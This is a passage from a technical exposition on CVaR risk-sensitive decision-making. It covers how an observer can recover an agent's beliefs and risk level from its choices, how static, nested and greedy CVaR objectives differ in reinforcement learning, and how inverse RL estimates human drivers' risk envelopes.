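Bets and penalty acts have only two outcomes each. Acts with more outcomes might separate events that these leave tied, and to rule that out one needs a formula for the value of any act at all. On a finite set of states, the value of an act $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\min_q \sum_s q(s)\,f(s),\qquad 0\le q(s)\le \frac{P(s)}{\alpha},\quad \sum_s q(s)=1 .$$

This is the dual form of CVaR, the lowest mean of the act under any reweighted probability $q$ in a permitted set. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it with the multiplier $q(s)/P(s)$, which must lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$. A state with $P(s) = 0$ therefore also has $q(s) = 0$.

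The dual form agrees with the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ because the mean is lowest when $q$ gives the worst state as much weight as allowed, then the next worst, and so on until the weights total 1. Only states in the tail receive weight, and each state's weight is its share of the tail.

A weight can never exceed 1, so the effective limit on a state is

$$c(s)=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{P(s)}{\alpha}\right),$$

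its probability cap. The cap is also the size of the value of a unit penalty act on that state.

Suppose a delivery robot assigns probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03 to clear weather, rain, snow and a storm, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. The caps are then 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose also that a route returns 8 in clear weather, 2 in rain, 5 in snow and −6 in a storm. The storm is the worst state, so it gets its full 0.3. Rain is the next worst and gets the remaining 0.7. The route is therefore worth $0.3\times(-6)+0.7\times 2=-0.4$. The definition gives the same value, since the worst tenth consists of the storm's 0.03 and 0.07 of the rain's 0.30, and $(0.03\times(-6)+0.07\times 2)/0.1=-0.4$. This value would be the same for any probability of rain from 0.07 upward, provided that the storm's stayed at 0.03.

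The cap magnifies the probabilities of rare events and truncates those of common ones. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study the magnification as a hazard for learning. CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad trajectory by as much as $1/\alpha$, so an error concentrated on bad trajectories can matter much more than it would to an agent that maximises the mean. The same factor is useful to an observer. At $\alpha=0.1$, a difference of 0.01 in the probability of a rare event changes the value of a unit penalty act by 0.1, while the same difference for a common event has no effect.

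### A complete ranking reveals the caps and nothing else

The dual form depends on $P$ and $\alpha$ only through the caps. Two agents with the same caps therefore give every act the same value, however many outcomes it has, and rank all acts identically, so no choice between acts can reveal more about $P$ or $\alpha$ than the caps do.

Conversely, agents with different caps make different choices in at least one decision. Suppose one agent has a cap of 0.7 on snow, another has a cap of 0.5, and each must choose between losing 0.6 for certain and losing 1 if it snows. The first agent takes the certain loss, and the second takes the gamble. By varying the certain loss, an observer can find any state's cap as precisely as she likes.

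Caps on single states are enough because they determine the caps on larger events. The cap on an event is the sum of the caps on its states, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For example, snow and storm together have a cap of $0.7+0.3=1$, which is also the cap implied by their combined probability of 0.1. Montes, Miranda and Destercke's *Pari-mutuel probabilities as an uncertainty model* uses the language of betting to show that the pari-mutuel model belongs to the theory of probability intervals, in which bounds on single states define the whole set of permitted probabilities.

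Many other cautious decision rules take a worst-case mean over a set of probabilities. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) calls this set the risk envelope and writes such rules in terms of the envelope alone, with the original probability $P$ absorbed into it. The envelope is enough to predict choices among the same acts. To identify the agent's belief, an observer has to recover $P$ from the envelope, which CVaR makes possible in some worlds but not in others.

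### When the caps determine the probabilities

We call a state rare if its probability is below $\alpha$ and common otherwise. A rare state has a cap $c(s)$ below 1, and its probability is $\alpha\,c(s)$. If a state is common, its cap is exactly 1, and the observer can infer only that its probability is at least $\alpha$. She can tell from the caps which states are rare even if she does not know $\alpha$.

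If every state is rare, the ranking reveals everything. The probabilities $\alpha\,c(s)$ must add up to 1, so the caps add up to $1/\alpha$, and

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\sum_s c(s)},\qquad P(s)=\frac{c(s)}{\sum_{s'}c(s')} .$$

For example, if twenty states each have a cap of 0.5, the caps sum to 10, so $\alpha$ must be 0.1 and each state must have probability 0.05. The observer does not need to know $\alpha$ beforehand.

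If exactly one state $t$ is common, the observer needs to know $\alpha$. She can then compute the probabilities of the rare states from their caps and give the remainder to $t$:

$$P(t)=1-\alpha\sum_{s\ne t}c(s).$$

If she doesn't know $\alpha$, she can repeat this calculation for many values of $\alpha$ and get a different belief each time, unless $t$ is certain. The only restriction is that the remainder must be at least $\alpha$, since otherwise $t$ would not be common. This requires $\alpha\le 1/\sum_s c(s)$, where the sum includes $t$.

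In the icy yard, the cautious robot, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a probability of 0.025 that the ice would give way, has caps of 0.25 on the ice giving way and 1 on the ice holding. The risk-neutral robot, with a probability of 0.25, has caps of 0.25 and 0.75. The two robots make the same choices between routes because each available route is either safe or at its worst when the ice gives way. An act with a loss of 1 if the ice *holds* would distinguish them, because the neutral robot would accept a sure loss of up to 0.75 to avoid it, and the cautious one a sure loss of up to 1. A complete ranking therefore rules out the neutral description of the cautious robot, but it does not rule out $\alpha=0.8$ with a probability of 0.2, or any smaller $\alpha$ with a probability of $\alpha/4$.

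If two or more states are common, an observer who knows $\alpha$ can work out the rare states' probabilities and the total left for the common ones, but usually not how that total is divided. Any division that gives each common state at least $\alpha$ fits the choices equally well. The choices determine the division only if the total is exactly $\alpha$ times the number of common states.

The relative probabilities of rare states can still be identified in all of these cases. If two states have caps of 0.7 and 0.3, the agent considers the first 7/3 times as likely as the second, whatever its $\alpha$ and however many common states there are. A state with a cap of 0 has probability zero under any $\alpha$.

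### One set of choices, many beliefs

The weather example has two common states, clear weather and rain. Each row of this table combines a value of $\alpha$ with a belief, and every row has caps of 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.3.

| $\alpha$ | Clear | Rain | Snow | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.100 |

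The agents described by these rows all value the route above at −0.4, and they also agree on the value of every other act. The agents in the top two rows disagree about whether clear weather or rain is more likely, but no choice at $\alpha=0.1$ can show which of these beliefs an agent holds. If the observer knows that $\alpha$ is 0.1, she can conclude only that the agent gives clear weather a probability between 0.1 and 0.8.

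If she does not know $\alpha$, she can conclude that it is at most 1/3, because the caps total 3. The probability of snow is then at most 0.233. The probability of clear weather could be almost anything between 0 and 1, because a very small $\alpha$ leaves nearly all the probability to be divided between clear weather and rain.

The difference between the top two rows affects no choice while $\alpha$ is 0.1, but it would matter if someone changed the agent's level of caution. Suppose an operator offers the agent a choice between losing 1 if the weather is clear and losing 1 if it rains. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent with either belief is indifferent. If the operator raises $\alpha$ to 0.5, an agent with the belief in the top row values these acts at −1 and −0.6 and chooses to lose 1 if it rains. An agent with the belief in the second row values them at −0.3 and −1 and chooses to lose 1 if the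 weather is clear.

### Splitting common events into rare ones

The observer can solve this problem by dividing the common events until every piece is rare. Suppose the agent also learns the result of a ten-sided die, rolled independently of the weather, and that returns may depend on both. There are now forty states, such as "clear weather and a 1". If the agent considers the die fair, it assigns a probability of 0.06 to each clear-weather state, and 0.03, 0.007 and 0.003 to each state with the other kinds of weather. At $\alpha=0.1$ the caps are 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03. Every state is rare and the forty caps add up to 10, so the observer can conclude that $\alpha$ is 0.1. The ten clear-weather caps add up to 6, so the agent's probability of clear weather is $6/10$.

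The beliefs in the table now lead to different choices. A penalty act on "clear weather and a 1" is worth −0.6 to an agent with the belief in the top row, −0.15 to an agent that gives clear weather a probability of 0.15, and −0.8 to the agent with $\alpha=0.05$.

The die need not be fair, and the observer need not know the agent's probabilities for its faces. She only has to add up the caps, because the agent's probabilities for the pieces of an event add up to its probability for the whole event. If she already knows $\alpha$, she can leave one common state undivided and find its probability by subtracting the probabilities of all the other states from 1.

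Liebrich and Wang (2025), in *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals*, develop this idea in general. They imagine a regulator who receives a bank's risk figures but does not know the probability model behind them, which the bank may not have disclosed truthfully. If the bank uses Expected Shortfall, the name for CVaR when one averages the largest losses, then in the notation used here a unit loss on $A$ has a risk of $\min(1,P(A)/\alpha)$. The regulator can cut any event $B$ into small pieces $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and compute

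$$P(B)=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^n \min\!\left(1,\frac{P(A_i)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Each term in the sum is a reported risk figure, and applying the same procedure to the whole set of states gives $1/\alpha$. Liebrich and Wang point out that nobody can know in advance how small the pieces must be, because this depends on the unknown $P$ and $\alpha$, so they treat the splitting as a limit. An observer who is sure that the rule is CVaR can tell from a piece's value that it is small enough, because a unit penalty act is worth more than −1 only if its event has probability below $\alpha$.

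Their main theorem covers many rules besides CVaR. It uses all measures whose integral over every act is no larger than the value that the rule assigns to that act. (A measure here is like a probability, except that its total need not be 1 and its weights may be negative.) If these measures have a smallest upper bound and it isn't zero, then that bound is a multiple of the probability that the rule uses. For CVaR the bound is $P/\alpha$, from which both $P$ and $\alpha$ can be recovered. For Value-at-Risk, which is a single quantile of the losses, the bound is zero, so they had to devise a modified procedure. The Value-at-Risk of a unit loss on an event is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the event is more probable than a threshold, while the CVaR of that loss rises with the event's probability until the probability reaches CVaR's own threshold.

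The theorem requires $P$ to be atomless, meaning that every event with positive probability contains an event with smaller but still positive probability. A finite world cannot satisfy this, so the recipe can return a wrong answer there without any sign of an error. In the four-state weather example, the smallest upper bound consists of the caps, 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing them by their total gives the bottom row of the table, with equal probabilities for clear weather and rain and an $\alpha$ of 1/3. These values reproduce every choice the robot makes, but $\alpha$ and all four probabilities are wrong.

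Liebrich and Wang's own, starker counterexample has two states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and a rule that uses only the outcome in the less likely state. The rule technically depends only on the distribution of outcomes, because different acts in this world always have different distributions. But the recipe returns a probability of 1 for the less likely state.

*Are reference measures of law-invariant functionals unique?* (Liebrich, 2022) considers rules that never rank an act lower for having better outcomes, and finely divisible probabilities, under which each event contains events of every smaller probability. It shows that such a rule fits at most one of these probabilities, unless the rule depends only on an act's best and worst possible outcomes. CVaR at a positive $\alpha$ depends on more than these extremes when events are finely divisible, so it fits only one. When all states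 are common, however, a CVaR agent ranks acts by their worst outcome alone, as it did with the four-colour urn. Its choices then show which states it considers possible, and that each has a probability of at least $\alpha$.

### Environments with few outcomes

Many small environments used in reinforcement-learning research lack the fine events that this method needs. Every state can have probability below $\alpha$ only if there are more than $1/\alpha$ states, so at least 11 at $\alpha=0.1$ and at least 101 at $\alpha=0.01$. A more cautious agent, with a smaller $\alpha$, needs an environment with more states before its choices reveal its beliefs. Having many states is still not enough if one of them, such as "nothing unusual happens", has most of the probability.

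Suppose a move in a gridworld succeeds with probability 0.8 and sends the agent left or right with probability 0.1 each. At $\alpha=0.1$, the agent judges a single move by its worst outcome alone, because each of the three outcomes has probability at least $\alpha$.

The returns must also differ between the finer events. The robot might have a detailed belief about the thickness of the ice in the yard, but if every thickness above some limit leads to the same return, no available act distinguishes between those thicknesses. "The ice would hold" is then a single state for every act, and the ranking reveals one cap for it. An experimenter who wants to add a die must therefore make the rewards depend on its result and retrain the agent.

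A longer episode provides finer events without a die. After eleven moves in the same gridworld, even the most likely sequence of results, eleven successes, has a probability of only about 0.086. Penalties that depend on the whole sequence could then reveal the agent's probabilities at $\alpha=0.1$, provided that the agent applies CVaR only once, to the total return from the start of the episode. An agent that applied CVaR again at every move would still treat each move's worst result as certain, so lengthening the episode would reveal nothing about the slip probabilities.

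## Establishing which risk objective the policy follows

CVaR judges a return distribution by its worst outcomes. An agent that makes a single decision has only one return distribution to judge, but in an episode with many decisions, a designer can apply CVaR in at least three ways. The resulting agents can choose differently even with the same beliefs and the same $\alpha$, so an observer has to establish which objective a policy follows.

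### Static, nested and greedy CVaR

Static CVaR applies to the total return, judged once from the start of the episode:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\dots\right).$$

Nested CVaR works backwards from the end. The value of an action is the CVaR of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next environment state, which is itself a CVaR:

$$D(x,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_{a'}D(X',a')\right].$$

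Each $D(x,a)$ is a single number, so a nested agent never needs the distribution of the whole remaining return. The greedy CVaR rule does need it:

$$Z(x,a)\overset{d}{=}R+\gamma Z(X',A'),\qquad A'=\arg\max_{a'}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[Z(X',a')\right],$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. CVaR decides which action comes next, but whole distributions pass back from step to step.

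Gagne and Dayan call the three approaches precommitted, nested and fixed, though many papers call nested CVaR "dynamic". All three coincide at $\alpha=1$ and as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

Nested CVaR applies CVaR again at each step, so its caution compounds. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, describe an agent that earns 1 if it survives a series of steps, each of which ends the episode with probability 0.05. At $\alpha=0.1$, that 5 percent chance makes up half of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, so a nested agent halves the value of the reward at every step. A risk-neutral agent that believed each step was fatal half the time would value the reward identically. Nested CVaR can also be less pessimistic than the CVaR of the whole return. With three steps to go, nested CVaR gives 0.125, while the CVaR of the whole return is 0 because the chance of failing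 before the end is about 0.14, so the worst 10 percent of outcomes are all failures.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose that with probability 0.1 an agent loses 10 and must then choose between 0 for sure and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 5 with probability 0.05. Otherwise the episode ends with a return of 0. The agent has learned all these probabilities correctly, its $\alpha$ is 0.1, and there is no discounting.

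| Criterion | Refuse | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total return, from the start | −10 | −9.3 |
| CVaR of the remaining return, at the decision | 0 | −2 |

The worst tenth of episodes are exactly those in which the agent loses 10. A static agent maximizes its average return over those episodes, so it takes the gamble, which adds 0.7 on average. A greedy agent considers only future rewards. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is half losses of 5 and half gains of 1, which averages −2, so the greedy agent declines. A nested agent declines for the same reason.

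This is an example of time inconsistency, in which the plan that looks best at the start no longer looks best by the same criterion when the agent has to carry it out. A static agent keeps to its plan by judging the later choice at a different risk level, which here rises from 0.1 to 1.

Suppose an observer sees the agent refuse, knows that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and wants to infer $p$, the probability that the agent gives to the loss of 5. If she assumes static CVaR, the gamble is worth $1-6p$ more than refusing, so she concludes that $p$ is at least 1/6. But the agent follows the greedy rule and has learned $p=0.05$. Under that rule the gamble is worth $1-60p$ when $p$ is at most 0.1, so she can infer from the refusal only that $p$ is at least 1/60. She could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a static agent with $p=0.05$ gambles and she assumes the greedy rule, she concludes that $p$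 is at most 1/60.

A static agent's choice also depends on how likely it thought the first loss was. If it gave that loss a probability $q$ above $\alpha$, only part of the losing branch fits in the tail, and the agent judges the gamble at level $\alpha/q$. With $p=0.05$, it refuses the gamble once $q$ exceeds 1/3. Its choice at a late decision is therefore evidence about $p$ and $q$ jointly, while a greedy agent's choice depends only on $p$.

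### Why the reward already collected matters

Static CVaR has no recursion over environment states alone. To get one, researchers rewrite it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\left\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(b-Z,0)\right]\right\},$$

where the best threshold $b$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return. For a fixed $b$, the best policy minimises the expected shortfall of the total below $b$. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that the agent can do this if its state includes one extra number, the threshold still to be met. This number starts at $b$ and changes from $s$ to $(s-r)/\gamma$ after a reward $r$. It carries the same information as the running total.

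The effect appears in a version of the example where the loss of 10 has probability 0.05 and the agent faces the gamble in the same environment state whether or not it has lost. The best threshold is then 0.

| Reward so far | Threshold left | Expected shortfall if it refuses | Expected shortfall if it gambles | Static choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 10 | 9.3 | Gamble |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Refuse |

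This policy has a CVaR of −4.65, compared with −5 for always refusing and −7 for always gambling. After the loss, every point won or lost changes the shortfall, so the agent maximises its mean return. Without the loss, only the gamble's bad outcome affects the shortfall.

An observer who ignores the running total can go wrong in two ways. If she has seen only episodes without the early loss, she may have watched the agent refuse hundreds of times and conclude that it always refuses in this state. But she hasn't seen it there with a total of −10, when it gambles. If her record includes both kinds of episode, she will see the agent gamble about 5 percent of the time and refuse the other 95 percent, which looks like an agent that prefers to refuse but sometimes acts at random.

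Collecting more reward can make a static agent either bolder or more cautious. Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), remark that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a lot. Gagne and Dayan found the reverse in their companion paper's navigation task, where the static agent passed close to a lava pit early on and, having survived, kept further away later. The shortfall formula allows for both. An agent far below its threshold maximises the mean, an agent so far above it that no outcome can bring it below is indifferent, and an agent in between is cautious.

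### The greedy rule optimises neither objective

The greedy rule can fail on both static and nested CVaR even when the optimal policy doesn't need the running total. Lim and Malik proved this with two small decision problems, given here with numbers that meet their conditions. A venture has two stages, each of which fails with probability 0.2. It returns 0 if both fail and 1 otherwise. The safe alternative returns 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

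In one problem, the agent chooses at the start between the whole venture and the safe payment of 0.01. The venture pays 0 with probability 0.04, so its CVaR is 0.6, and both the static and the greedy agent take it. The nested agent values the second stage at 0 because that stage fails more than a tenth of the time. The first stage also fails more than a tenth of the time, so the nested agent values the whole venture at 0 and takes the safe payment.

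In the other problem, the first stage runs automatically, and the agent chooses only if that stage fails. The greedy agent compares the second stage's CVaR of 0 with the safe 0.01 and takes the 0.01, which lowers the CVaR of the whole episode to 0.01. The static agent continues to the second stage, which gives the whole episode a CVaR of 0.6.

| Objective | Choice at the start | Choice after the first failure |
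|---|---|---|
| Static | Venture | Continue |
| Greedy | Venture | Safe payment |
| Nested | Safe payment | Safe payment |

These calculations use exact distributions, so more training or a larger network would not remove the disagreement.

The experiments show a similar effect on a slightly larger scale. In a task with three successive decisions, one action has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For any $\alpha$ above about 0.63, the best fixed policy always takes the riskier action, since high and low rewards partly cancel over three steps. The greedy rule takes the safer action at the last step whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.83, because it ignores the rewards already earned. In the Atari game Asterix, the greedy agent did worse than a risk-neutral one in both mean and CVaR. However, Lim and Malik used only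 three random seeds and warned that longer training might change the outcome.

But the greedy rule doesn't always score badly. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) compared it with their own static method in a simulated trading task. At $\alpha=0.5$, the greedy agent had a CVaR of 0.14 and the static agent 0.27. At $\alpha=0.2$, the greedy agent did slightly better, with −0.17 against −0.21. A good CVaR score is therefore poor evidence that a policy was trained to maximise static CVaR.

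### Why tracking the risk level fails

Another family of methods for static CVaR tracks the current risk level instead of the running total. It uses the dual form of CVaR, which is the lowest mean under any permitted reweighting of the probabilities. If the reweighting multiplies the probability of moving to $x'$ by $\xi$, the agent judges everything after $x'$ at level $\alpha\xi$. In the refusal example, the losing branch has a multiplier of 10, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1. Risk levels are easier to put on a grid than running totals because they lie between 0 and 1. Researchers also hoped that one computation would yield the best policy for every starting $\alpha$.

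In 2023 Hau and colleagues published an environment in which this method returns a suboptimal policy, and Godbout and Durand worked out why. A fair coin flip sends the agent to $s_1$, where it has three actions, or to $s_2$, where it has no choice. At $\alpha=0.5$ the method returns a policy that takes $a_2$ in $s_1$ if the risk level there is 0.5 or less, and $a_1$ if it is higher. To evaluate this policy, the method searches for the worst reweighting one step at a time. The reweighting it finds leaves the coin fair, so the risk level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes $a_2$.

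But once the agent takes $a_2$, the worst half of its episodes are those that pass through $s_1$. The correct calculation puts all the weight on them, which raises the level in $s_1$ to 1. The method cannot combine that weight with $a_2$, because at level 1 its policy would switch to $a_1$, so it misses the true worst case and overestimates the policy's CVaR. Godbout and Durand prove that these errors are always overestimates and never occur for policies that depend only on the environment state.

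The same environment shows that no single policy of this kind can be best for all starting levels. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best actions in $s_1$ are $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_1$, respectively. The risk level on reaching $s_1$ is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the environment state and the risk level must behave the same way in each. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each starting level.

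An observer should therefore not assume that an agent trained this way maximises static CVaR at its nominal $\alpha$. The problem also affects a well-known comparison by Gagne and Dayan, who solved a gridworld at $\alpha=0.18$ with rewards of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into lava. The static policy heads right from every position, the greedy one starts to the right but turns back after slipping towards the lava, and the nested one leaves by the left at once. Gagne and Dayan computed the static policy by tracking risk levels, so the result for that policy needs checking with a method that tracks the running total.

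### Recent methods for static objectives

Moghimi and Ku add the accumulated reward and the current discount factor to the state of a QR-DQN agent. Their method handles a single CVaR or a weighted mixture of CVaRs at several levels. It alternates between improving the policy for a fixed target function and updating that function using the returns learned for the initial state. The objective rises with each round, but they do not prove that it reaches the best possible value.

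They also show how to calculate the risk level a static agent applies to a later choice. Apart from a correction for ties, this level is the probability, at that point, that the episode's total return will be at or below the $\alpha$-quantile computed at the start. In their example, a starting level of 0.4 becomes 0.5 in one later state and 0.25 in another. An observer with access to the critic can use this calculation to interpret individual choices.

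Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total "stock" and let the designer set its initial value. Depending on that value, a single trained network of their agent, DηN, could aim for different final scores in Pong.

Bäuerle and Ott's formulation gives the agent no reward signal until the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. In the gamble above, winning counts as 1 after the early loss and 0 without it, while losing counts as −5 in both cases. The gamble's expected value is therefore 0.7 after the early loss and −0.25 without it, which gives the same choices as before. The method finds policies for all risk levels in one run. This is consistent with Godbout and Durand's result, because these policies depend on the running total,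 and $\alpha$ only determines the starting threshold.

Lim and Malik's alternative to the greedy rule learns one return distribution per action and tracks the threshold while acting. Its guarantee covers only environments where some optimal policy can ignore the running total. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) points out that nobody has proved that the method's training converges, and that the method estimates the threshold from the learned distribution, which can be wrong.

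### Identifying the objective

The most reliable way to identify the objective is to read the training code.

1. Check the network's inputs. A running total, stock, budget or remaining threshold indicates a static method. A risk level that changes during the episode indicates the dual method. (The quantile level that IQN takes as an input is neither.)
2. Check what the training target passes back. A single CVaR for each action indicates nested CVaR, and a full set of quantiles indicates a static or greedy method.
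3. Check how the target picks the next action. The greedy rule averages the lowest quantiles of the remaining return, while a static method minimises the expected shortfall below a threshold. Moghimi and Ku's training loss differs from QR-DQN's only in the extra inputs and this choice of action, so the difference may amount to a few lines.
4. Check that the deployed agent picks actions in the same way as the training target.

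Without the code, the observer needs choices where the objectives lead to different actions, and many data sets contain none. When Gagne and Dayan refitted the data from their 792 gamblers with each form of CVaR, the results were equivalent. Lim and Malik's two problems separate the objectives if the agent has trained on both. At $\alpha=0.1$, the pattern in the table above holds whenever the agent gives each failure a probability of at least 0.1 and gives both failures occurring together a probability below 0.099. The observer therefore needs only a rough idea of what the agent believes about the venture.

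She can also bring the agent to the same environment state with different running totals. If a deterministic agent acts differently, it is following neither the greedy rule nor nested CVaR, since both depend on the environment state alone. For this test, the environment state must not include the total, as it does in Atari games that display the score. If the agent acts the same way each time, all three objectives remain possible, because a static agent may prefer the same action at each total or may have no access to the total.

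If the objective is still uncertain after these tests, the observer should keep only the conclusions that hold under every remaining candidate. In the refusal example, she can say that the agent gives the loss of 5 a probability of at least 1/60.

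## Separating beliefs from risk level and reward

An observer who knows that an agent maximises CVaR but doesn't know its $\alpha$ may be unable to tell caution from pessimism. In the icy yard, where a crash is the only thing that can go wrong, a cautious robot that has $\alpha=0.1$ and puts the chance of a crash at 0.02 chooses the same routes as a pessimistic one that maximises its mean return and puts the chance at 0.2.

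### When caution looks like pessimism

Offering routes with other dangers doesn't always help. Say there is also a goods lift, which the cautious robot expects to jam with probability 0.05. A pessimist that puts the crash at 0.2 and the jam at 0.5 still makes the same choices. To see why, let $B$ be the set of states of the world in which anything can go wrong, and suppose the agent gives $B$ a total probability of at most $\alpha$. An act $f$ that returns $c$ outside $B$, and $c$ or less inside it, is worth

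$$\sum_{s\in B}\frac{P(s)}{\alpha}\,f(s)+\left(1-\frac{P(B)}{\alpha}\right)c .$$

This is also the mean return for an agent that multiplies every probability inside $B$ by $1/\alpha$ and lowers the probabilities outside $B$ so that the total remains 1. The same inflated belief gives the correct value for every act of this kind, so comparing these acts cannot reveal caution.

The same problem arises when the states have the same order, from worst to best, under every act, because CVaR then gives them the same weights for every act. In the earlier weather example, the robot puts a weight of 0.3 on the storm and 0.7 on the rain for every route that does worst in a storm and next worst in rain. An observer who saw only such routes, and assumed that the robot maximised its mean return, could conclude that it never expects clear weather.

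The observer can separate the two explanations by using acts whose bad outcomes fall in different events, provided that the events together have a probability above $\alpha$. Suppose a third danger, a locked gate, has probability 0.06, and at most one of the three dangers can happen. The cautious robot would give up as much as 0.2 of reward to avoid a loss of 1 from the crash, 0.5 to avoid the same loss from the jam, and 0.6 to avoid it from the gate. A robot that maximises its mean reward would give up at most the probability it assigns to each event, and the probabilities of three mutually exclusive events cannot add up to 1.3. Pessimism alone therefore can't explain these choices. The observer can also conclude that $\alpha$ is at most $1/1.3$, or about 0.77. To find $\alpha$ exactly, she needs penalties on a complete set of rare events, whose probability caps add up to $1/\alpha$.

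### The reward as a third unknown

So far the observer has known how bad a crash is for the robot. She usually doesn't know how bad an outcome is for a person or an animal. She can read a trained agent's reward function, but the agent may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with reward in training. For example, if every crash in training happened in the icy yard, the robot may have learned to avoid the yard itself.

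Suppose a safe crossing returns 10 and a crash returns $L$ less. As long as the crash probability $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the short route is worth $10-pL/\alpha$. Three quite different robots then give it the same value:

| Description | Crash probability $p$ | $\alpha$ | Loss from a crash $L$ | Value of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.02 | 0.1 | 20 | 6 |
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 6 |
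| Very averse to crashes | 0.02 | 1 | 200 | 6 |

Adding a known fine of 10 to every crash distinguishes the last robot from the other two. Once all three have learned about the fine, the value of the short route falls to 4 for the cautious and pessimistic robots, but only to 5.8 for the robot that already counted a crash as a loss of 200.

The observer can also measure the loss from a crash by offering the robot choices between certain outcomes, since neither belief nor risk level affects those choices. If the robot accepts a certain crash in exchange for 21 units of extra reward but refuses it for 19, the loss is about 20 units. This measurement applies to uncertain choices only if the loss is the same in every state of the world, and Baccelli's examples of state-dependent utility cast doubt on that assumption.

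### A risk measure and a cost function from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent maximises its mean return. Singh and colleagues drop that assumption and estimate both a person's costs (negated rewards) and their attitude to risk.

They assume that the person minimises a coherent risk measure, a broad class that includes CVaR. Such a measure is the worst-case mean cost over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope, which they estimate. The person knows how the system moves and which disturbances can occur, but need not know how likely they are. The algorithm works as follows for a single decision with a known cost function.

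1. Start with an envelope that contains every possible probability distribution over the disturbances.
2. For each observed action, find the distributions under which that action would satisfy the conditions for being optimal, and compute the highest mean cost that any of them gives it.
3. Remove from the envelope every distribution under which the action would have a higher mean cost than that.

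The remaining set always contains the person's true envelope. In a simulated problem with three disturbances, the set came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations from a suitable range of situations and a strictly convex cost, the method predicts every action correctly, but this does not guarantee that the envelope itself is correct.

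If the cost function is unknown too, they write it as a weighted sum of features such as distance and speed. Each probability then appears only multiplied by a weight, as $p$ and $L$ do above. The method estimates all these products, then separates the probabilities from the weights by using the fact that each set sums to 1. For example, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.24 and 0.56 for one disturbance and 0.06 and 0.14 for the other. Adding the products for each disturbance gives the probabilities, and adding them for each feature gives the weights. This works only if all the products can be estimated from the data and each feature has the same weight whichever disturbance occurs. In the icy yard, the choices determine only one product, so the method can't be used there.

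Ten people then played a driving game in which they had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not these probabilities. After a minute of practice, each drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it. Because driving involves a sequence of decisions, Singh and colleagues applied the risk measure again at each planning stage, as in nested CVaR. They fitted the envelope and the cost weights by maximum likelihood.

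The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance with 2.6 to 22.0 percent less error, depending on the driver, than a model in which drivers minimise their mean cost under the true probabilities. For relative speed along the road, the change ranged from a 0.3 percent increase in error to a 23.1 percent reduction. The gains were largest for drivers who seemed cautious, and the two models performed about equally well for a driver who seemed risk-neutral.

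The driver with the largest gains kept about six car-lengths back, and her fitted envelope gave braking a probability of between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true value was 0.3. A CVaR agent's envelope always contains its own belief, because leaving the probabilities unchanged is one of the permitted reweightings. So if she was using CVaR and the range is accurate, caution alone cannot explain it, and she must have thought braking more likely than it was. The two ends of the range would then determine both her belief $P$ and her risk level $\alpha$. The upper end is $P/\alpha$ and the lower end is $1-(1-P)/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be about 0.74 and $P$ about 0.63, which would make her mildly cautious with a badly mistaken belief. This calculation is only an illustration, since Singh and colleagues do not assume CVaR and suspect that their model slightly overfitted her minute of data.

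Their comparison cannot settle the question either, because the risk-neutral model had to use the true probabilities and so was wrong about any driver with mistaken beliefs, cautious or not. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral model with free probabilities. If that model predicted as well as the envelope did, the envelope's improvement over the original risk-neutral model would be evidence of pessimism rather than caution.

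### Methods that supply the agent's probabilities

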